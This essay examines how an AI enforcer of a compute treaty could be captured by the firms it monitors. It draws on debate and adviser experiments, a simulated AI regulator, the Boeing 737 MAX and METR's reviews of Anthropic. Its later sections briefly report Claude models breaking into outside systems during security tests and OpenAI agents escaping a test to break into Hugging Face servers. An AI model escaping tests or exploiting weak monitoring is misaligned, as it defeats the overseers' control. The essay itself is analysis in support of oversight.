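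The advisers could make false statements, so the experiment tests deception more directly than selective disclosure. The models reliably distinguished helpful from harmful advice when Robinson and colleagues asked them to estimate the value of the advised action before taking it. The researchers then built software that used these estimates to decide when to follow the adviser. The software helped restore the models' original performance and kept most of the benefit of good advice. Designers may therefore be able to correct a model's tendency to follow an adviser.

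Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a similar gap between what models notice and what they decide, but without an interested adviser. Xu gave four models evidence for and against each of 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset. The models could answer that the evidence conflicted, but they chose a side in 21 to 48 percent of cases. A panel of three models, deciding by vote, chose a side in 19 percent. When Xu later asked two of the models whether the evidence was mixed, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. These errors cannot favour a supplier, because no interested party had chosen the evidence. But an enforcer that made the same errors would clear or accuse owners when it should have asked for more information.

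The order in which an AI receives evidence seems to matter less than whether any is missing. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received each trial's evidence in three stages, with either the prosecution's or the defence's strongest points first. Large models such as GPT-5 formed beliefs fairly close to those that probability theory recommends, and the order only partly affected them. Small models were less consistent. However, the models in this experiment eventually received all the evidence, whereas an owner who chose what to disclose would keep some of it from the enforcer.

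The errors that Robinson and colleagues found favour the party supplying the information, but capture also requires that bias to last. In all these experiments, the models made separate judgements and did not learn afterwards which advice had been wrong, so the results don't show whether an AI enforcer would keep trusting an owner whose reports turned out to be false.

### One adviser or two

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have compared a single adviser, called a consultant, with a debate between two advisers who argue for opposite answers. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates helped judges when the advisers could see a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found smaller or no gains that year when the judge could see the same information as the advisers. Monitoring a data centre is more like the case with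 the hidden text, except that the owner may be the only adviser who can see the hidden information.

Later results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), all five types of judge assessed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing a consultant, by up to 19 percentage points. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7 percent of the time.

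In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human and AI judges to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers, and each consultant argued for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

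| Judge | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 85% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 93% → 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 92% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 86% → 85% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Not tested | 72% → 48% |

People and GPT-5.2 were more accurate after debates, while Gemma-3-4B was less accurate after debates and Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate after hearing a consultant. The other changes were small enough to be due to chance. People had much more room to improve, since the larger models were already right more than 80 percent of the time. Even after debates, people were less accurate than every model except Gemma-3-4B, the smallest in the table.

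In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false general belief about the subject. After it heard a consultant, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent when the starting belief was true and rose from 11 to 21 percent when the belief was false. Both changes would occur if the model partly followed the consultant, whichever side the consultant took. But random confusion would also have moved both figures towards 50 percent, so this result alone does not show that the consultant swayed the model.

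Debates had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose slightly, to 93 percent, when its starting belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 percent when that belief was false. With two opposed advisers, the model could apparently find support for whatever it already believed. If this is true in general, a rival's arguments might stop an owner from steering a neutral enforcer but fail to correct one that had already adopted the owner's assumptions. Some other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for instance, rose from 4 to 20 percent after debates when its starting belief was false.

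Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, provide better evidence about the direction of the errors. They gave models 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The stronger model was defending its own answer, unlike a consultant, who has to defend an assigned side. Its arguments made judges more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. An honest owner who had made a mistake could mislead an enforcer in the same way.

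The researchers then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. With the critic, the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested. The judges in those pairs were Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of argument. On the programming problems, hearing from a second consultant instead of a critic did not help.

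Only some of the judges began with a bias towards the stronger model. Before seeing any arguments, the Qwen and Gemini judges accepted too many wrong answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many correct ones. A principal could use such differences when choosing a model for an enforcer, but it would have to measure them on the kind of work the enforcer does.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference because it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own check 67 to 82 percent of the time after hearing only from the stronger model, but 16 to 31 percent of the time with a critic. This resembles the soft capture of a regulator that passes on somebody else's analysis, except that the judge relied on a critic rather than on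 the party it was judging.

Adding an opponent is therefore a useful precaution only if the opponent knows something the enforcer does not and the enforcer still checks the opponent's claims. A rival state with its own intelligence about a data centre could meet the first condition. A second AI that read only the records the owner selected might find mistakes in them, but it could not report what the owner left out.

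### A simulated AI regulator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models play the companies that develop AI, the investors who fund them, and the regulator. The regulator sees public test scores, incident reports and news coverage, but not the products' actual capabilities or how satisfied their users are.

The regulator sees only each product's best result so far, which is meant to imitate how companies report their scores in public. If a product's true score is 70 and chance typically moves each result by 2 points, the best of ten results will average about 73. Every published result is real, but selecting the best one biases the score in the company's favour, and the bias grows with the number of attempts. A regulator that knew the number of attempts could allow for this.

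Dave and colleagues also tested whether it helps for the evaluator to keep its test questions secret, so that companies can't prepare for a particular test. When the language models played the companies, secrecy narrowed the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of the 13 tests. It widened the gap on the other three because the secret versions gave more credit for skills the companies had already concentrated on. Taking control of a test away from the party it judges usually helped, but someone still had to make sure the new test measured the right thing.

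In one run, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the regulator, the leading company had a critical safety incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. This is weak evidence of leniency, because it comes from a single run and the simulation makes the regulator wait between interventions. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast. But the delay illustrates a problem with relying on public reports, because many of the company's customers had already left by the time the regulator ordered the audit.

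## Whose expertise the enforcer would rely on

An enforcer with complete and genuine records still needs to know how to interpret them. If it learned how from the firms it polices, the firms' assumptions could shape its decisions even if nobody withheld anything. The American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can happen to a human agency with strong legal powers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

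The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but Boeing's engineers know far more about Boeing's designs than the FAA's do. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA office that oversaw these employees had about 45 staff for about 1,500 of them.

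The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed and let it tilt the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

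The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the 2016 change to MCAS. FAA test-flight staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff, who then left MCAS out of their report. It was also missing from airlines' manuals. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

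An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software to assess the company's plans independently. Boeing had described the software in fragments to separate groups, which made its overall effect hard to see. The House of Representatives' transportation committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

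The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, identified a different failure. Boeing had assumed, in line with the FAA's own guidance, that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS and correct it within seconds, but it had not tested how they would react to the many simultaneous alarms that a broken sensor would cause.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them. It also required the FAA to check assumptions about human behaviour before delegating work on a critical design feature, and set penalties for managers who put pressure on employees doing FAA work. In 2019 the FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume, and the company and the FAA now issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

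### Missing data and missing expertise

The inquiries describe two problems at the FAA: missing data and missing expertise. The FAA was missing data about MCAS, because even a competent outsider who had never worked with Boeing would not have learned from the FAA's files that MCAS had become more powerful if the files did not mention it. The FAA was missing expertise about pilots' reactions, because an outsider who read the same files and understood how people respond to alarms might well have questioned the assumption about how pilots would react.

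More data would not have corrected the assumption about pilots. More expertise would have helped with the undisclosed change only if it had led somebody to ask about it. An AI enforcer would probably have helped most with the scattered descriptions of MCAS, because it could have read them all and worked out their combined effect.

Neither problem explains what happened between the crashes. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that MAX planes could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had warned pilots after the first crash, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It had the expertise to estimate the risk, but it lacked the willingness to ground the planes, or a rule for when to do so.

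Chip efficiency involves both kinds of gap. The enforcer needs data on how a particular job ran and knowledge of what efficiency such jobs usually reach. A capable AI might know the usual range as well as the owner's engineers do, as optimists expect. But it would still have to ask them about an unusual technique they had never published, and it might not know to ask.

### Models supplied by monitored parties

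The companies that a cap on training would restrict also make the most capable models. If the enforcer ran on one of those models, it would have been trained by one of the companies it was supposed to police.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already tried something similar on a small scale. It gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to staff messages, internal documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It then asked the model to review the company's report on its models' risks. This could reveal mistakes that a busy colleague would miss, but Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could read and set the question.

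An enforcer built this way would learn some of what counts as normal practice from its maker. If a developer's staff rated the model's answers during training and preferred those that treated a certain kind of large experiment as routine, the model might later clear such experiments at every site it inspected, including rivals' sites. This would benefit the whole industry, even if nobody intended it.

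The enforcer might also have to rely on tests developed by others. Some treaties would limit a model's abilities instead of how much computing went into it, and outsiders already struggle to measure those abilities. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model (METR 2026). The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR relied partly on additional evidence from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 was probably in line with the recent trend.

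Finally, the enforcer might need its maker to fix faults, supply updates or run the model. A disagreement about a breach could then threaten the service, and an update could change the enforcer's judgement without anyone noticing. The principal could avoid much of this by running its own copy of the model and testing each update on old cases before accepting it.

If the principal bought models from several suppliers, it could adapt the earlier test for capture to check whether each model favours its maker. Suppose it prepares 400 case files about developer A and 400 about developer B, and half the files in each set involve breaches. A model from each developer then estimates the probability of a breach in each of the 800 files.

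| | Average for files about A | Average for files about B |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 41% | 50% |
| B's model | 48% | 45% |

A's model rates A's files 9 points lower than B's, while B's model rates them 3 points higher. If A's files simply looked more innocent, both models would rate them lower. The difference between the models is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6 if individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. On average, each model is 6 points more lenient towards its maker than the other model is. The models' ratings of each other's makers average 49 percent, close to the correct 50, so there is little sign of leniency towards the industry as a whole.

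The principal could respond by never letting a model judge its own developer. It would then have to watch for models that were harsh on their developers' rivals, since the developers might gain from that.

Using a model that anyone can download would solve the problem of support, because its maker could not withdraw or change it. Outside researchers could also examine the model. But the monitored parties could examine it too, and practise on their own copies until they knew which explanations it accepted.

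Training its own model would give the enforcer the most independence. But the draft treaty caps the size of training runs, so its parties would have to either exempt the enforcer or leave it to adapt an existing model with a smaller run. Many of the people able to do that work would have learned how at the monitored firms.

### Who informs today's regulators

Regulators of AI are still human, and several studies have looked at where they get their information. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. In 15 interviews, the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, or supply the standards and measurements that everyone else adopts. In nine, the experts mentioned companies controlling what information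 they released.

These interviews took place before the first American state laws on the most advanced models and included nobody from industry. They record what informed critics believed but do not show that any particular policy changed. Still, agenda-setting closely resembles the expertise problem, because a regulator that adopts a company's way of measuring risk relies on that company's judgement as well as its data.

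Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, after removing short comments and mass mailings. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

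This is quite different from the EPA's air pollution rules, where industry supplied most of the comments, perhaps partly because AI policy attracts more researchers than toxic emissions from one kind of factory do. But the two studies also measured different things. Tran and colleagues counted the sources that commenters cited, so a company's unpublished figure would not count, even if the regulator found it more useful than a dozen published papers. They also did not cover private meetings, and at the EPA most of the contact came before the public could comment.

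The influence of comments on rules is uncertain. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies mentioning comments to protect themselves in court.

The researchers relied on models from the industry whose influence they were studying. A Google model extracted the citations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 classified the sources that simpler methods could not. Half of Claude's classifications were high-confidence, and the researchers classified the rest by hand. They also checked 623 of the high-confidence ones and found three mistakes. An enforcer's principal could safely rely on the industry's expertise in this way for questions that people can easily check, such as whether a link leads to a court ruling, but a verdict that a training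 run was harmless is much harder to check.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

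Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these summaries omit the underlying test results and that neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them. Developers also make some of the important judgements. A developer sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that should prompt a risk review. A developer that retrained a model a little every day could treat each change as too small to report.

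The power to demand documents helps a regulator only if it knows what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe this problem as circular, because regulators need information to establish their authority over a system and need that authority to get the information. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, though registration does not reveal which models they use internally. California instead protects employees who work on serious risks if they report concerns.

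Illinois goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state as the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could examine evidence that a summary leaves out. The benefit will probably depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

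METR's reviews of Anthropic show what a body with its own expertise can add to a company's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, which was fuller than the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

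METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

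METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all its evidence and still criticised it, which is some reassurance that dependence does not always lead to capture. But the public saw a more favourable selection of the evidence than METR did, whatever Anthropic's reasons for withholding the rest. And if a developer's own report can't confidently rule out hidden aims in its models, a principal that bought an enforcer from that developer could not be sure the enforcer had no hidden preference for its maker.

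METR had also shown some independence earlier in the year. In May, it reviewed what Anthropic's previous risk report said about models that could automate AI research (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response, and it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had considered only the company's evidence.

In mid-October Anthropic began to give METR much more access. Six METR staff received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis but kept a right to redact confidential information.

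METR published the results of a high-access assessment in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe the omitted material in general terms.

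Greater access therefore let METR see more but made its work harder for outsiders to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can spot an evaluator that is too friendly to the company. Cotra also warns that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might escape human control. An enforcer could not rely on the companies for that expertise, because they don't have it either.

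Even a company's knowledge of its own records can be incomplete. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company discovered them in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. METR's investigation helped uncover the missing data, although Anthropic's staff and model did the searching.

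### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Outside experts often need insiders to explain what they are looking at, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how delicate this reliance can be. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

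About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak attributed the firing to OpenAI's objections to how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had raised these objections without elaborating, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

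OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled.

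The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss somebody who shares secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But the researchers feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly about safety, which could happen even if OpenAI acted fairly. An employee who doesn't know which conversation went too far may say less to the next evaluator, who would then have the same documents but less help understanding them.

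### How far these cases apply to an AI enforcer

Some weaknesses in these cases are human ones that an AI would largely avoid. An FAA office with 45 people could not follow the work of 1,500, but enough copies of an AI could. METR staff who work inside Anthropic for months may come to see things as their colleagues there do, whereas a principal could replace an AI enforcer's working copies with fresh ones after every inspection.

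METR also worked largely by permission, while an enforcer with a proper mandate could demand documents and protect the employees who explained them. That would be a real improvement, but the FAA had wide legal powers and still did not learn in time how powerful MCAS had become. Congress later required manufacturers to disclose changes to critical systems without being asked. A treaty could require the same for new training methods, with penalties for leaving them out.

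The comparison is least reassuring about the source of the enforcer's expertise. METR and the FAA could hire people from universities, other countries or rival firms, who could disagree with one another. An AI enforcer might get all its expertise from one or two models made by the parties it monitors. It could have more expertise than any human regulator and still share its makers' blind spots. The principal would therefore need some people who understood the technology well enough to test the enforcer and whose jobs did not depend on its makers.
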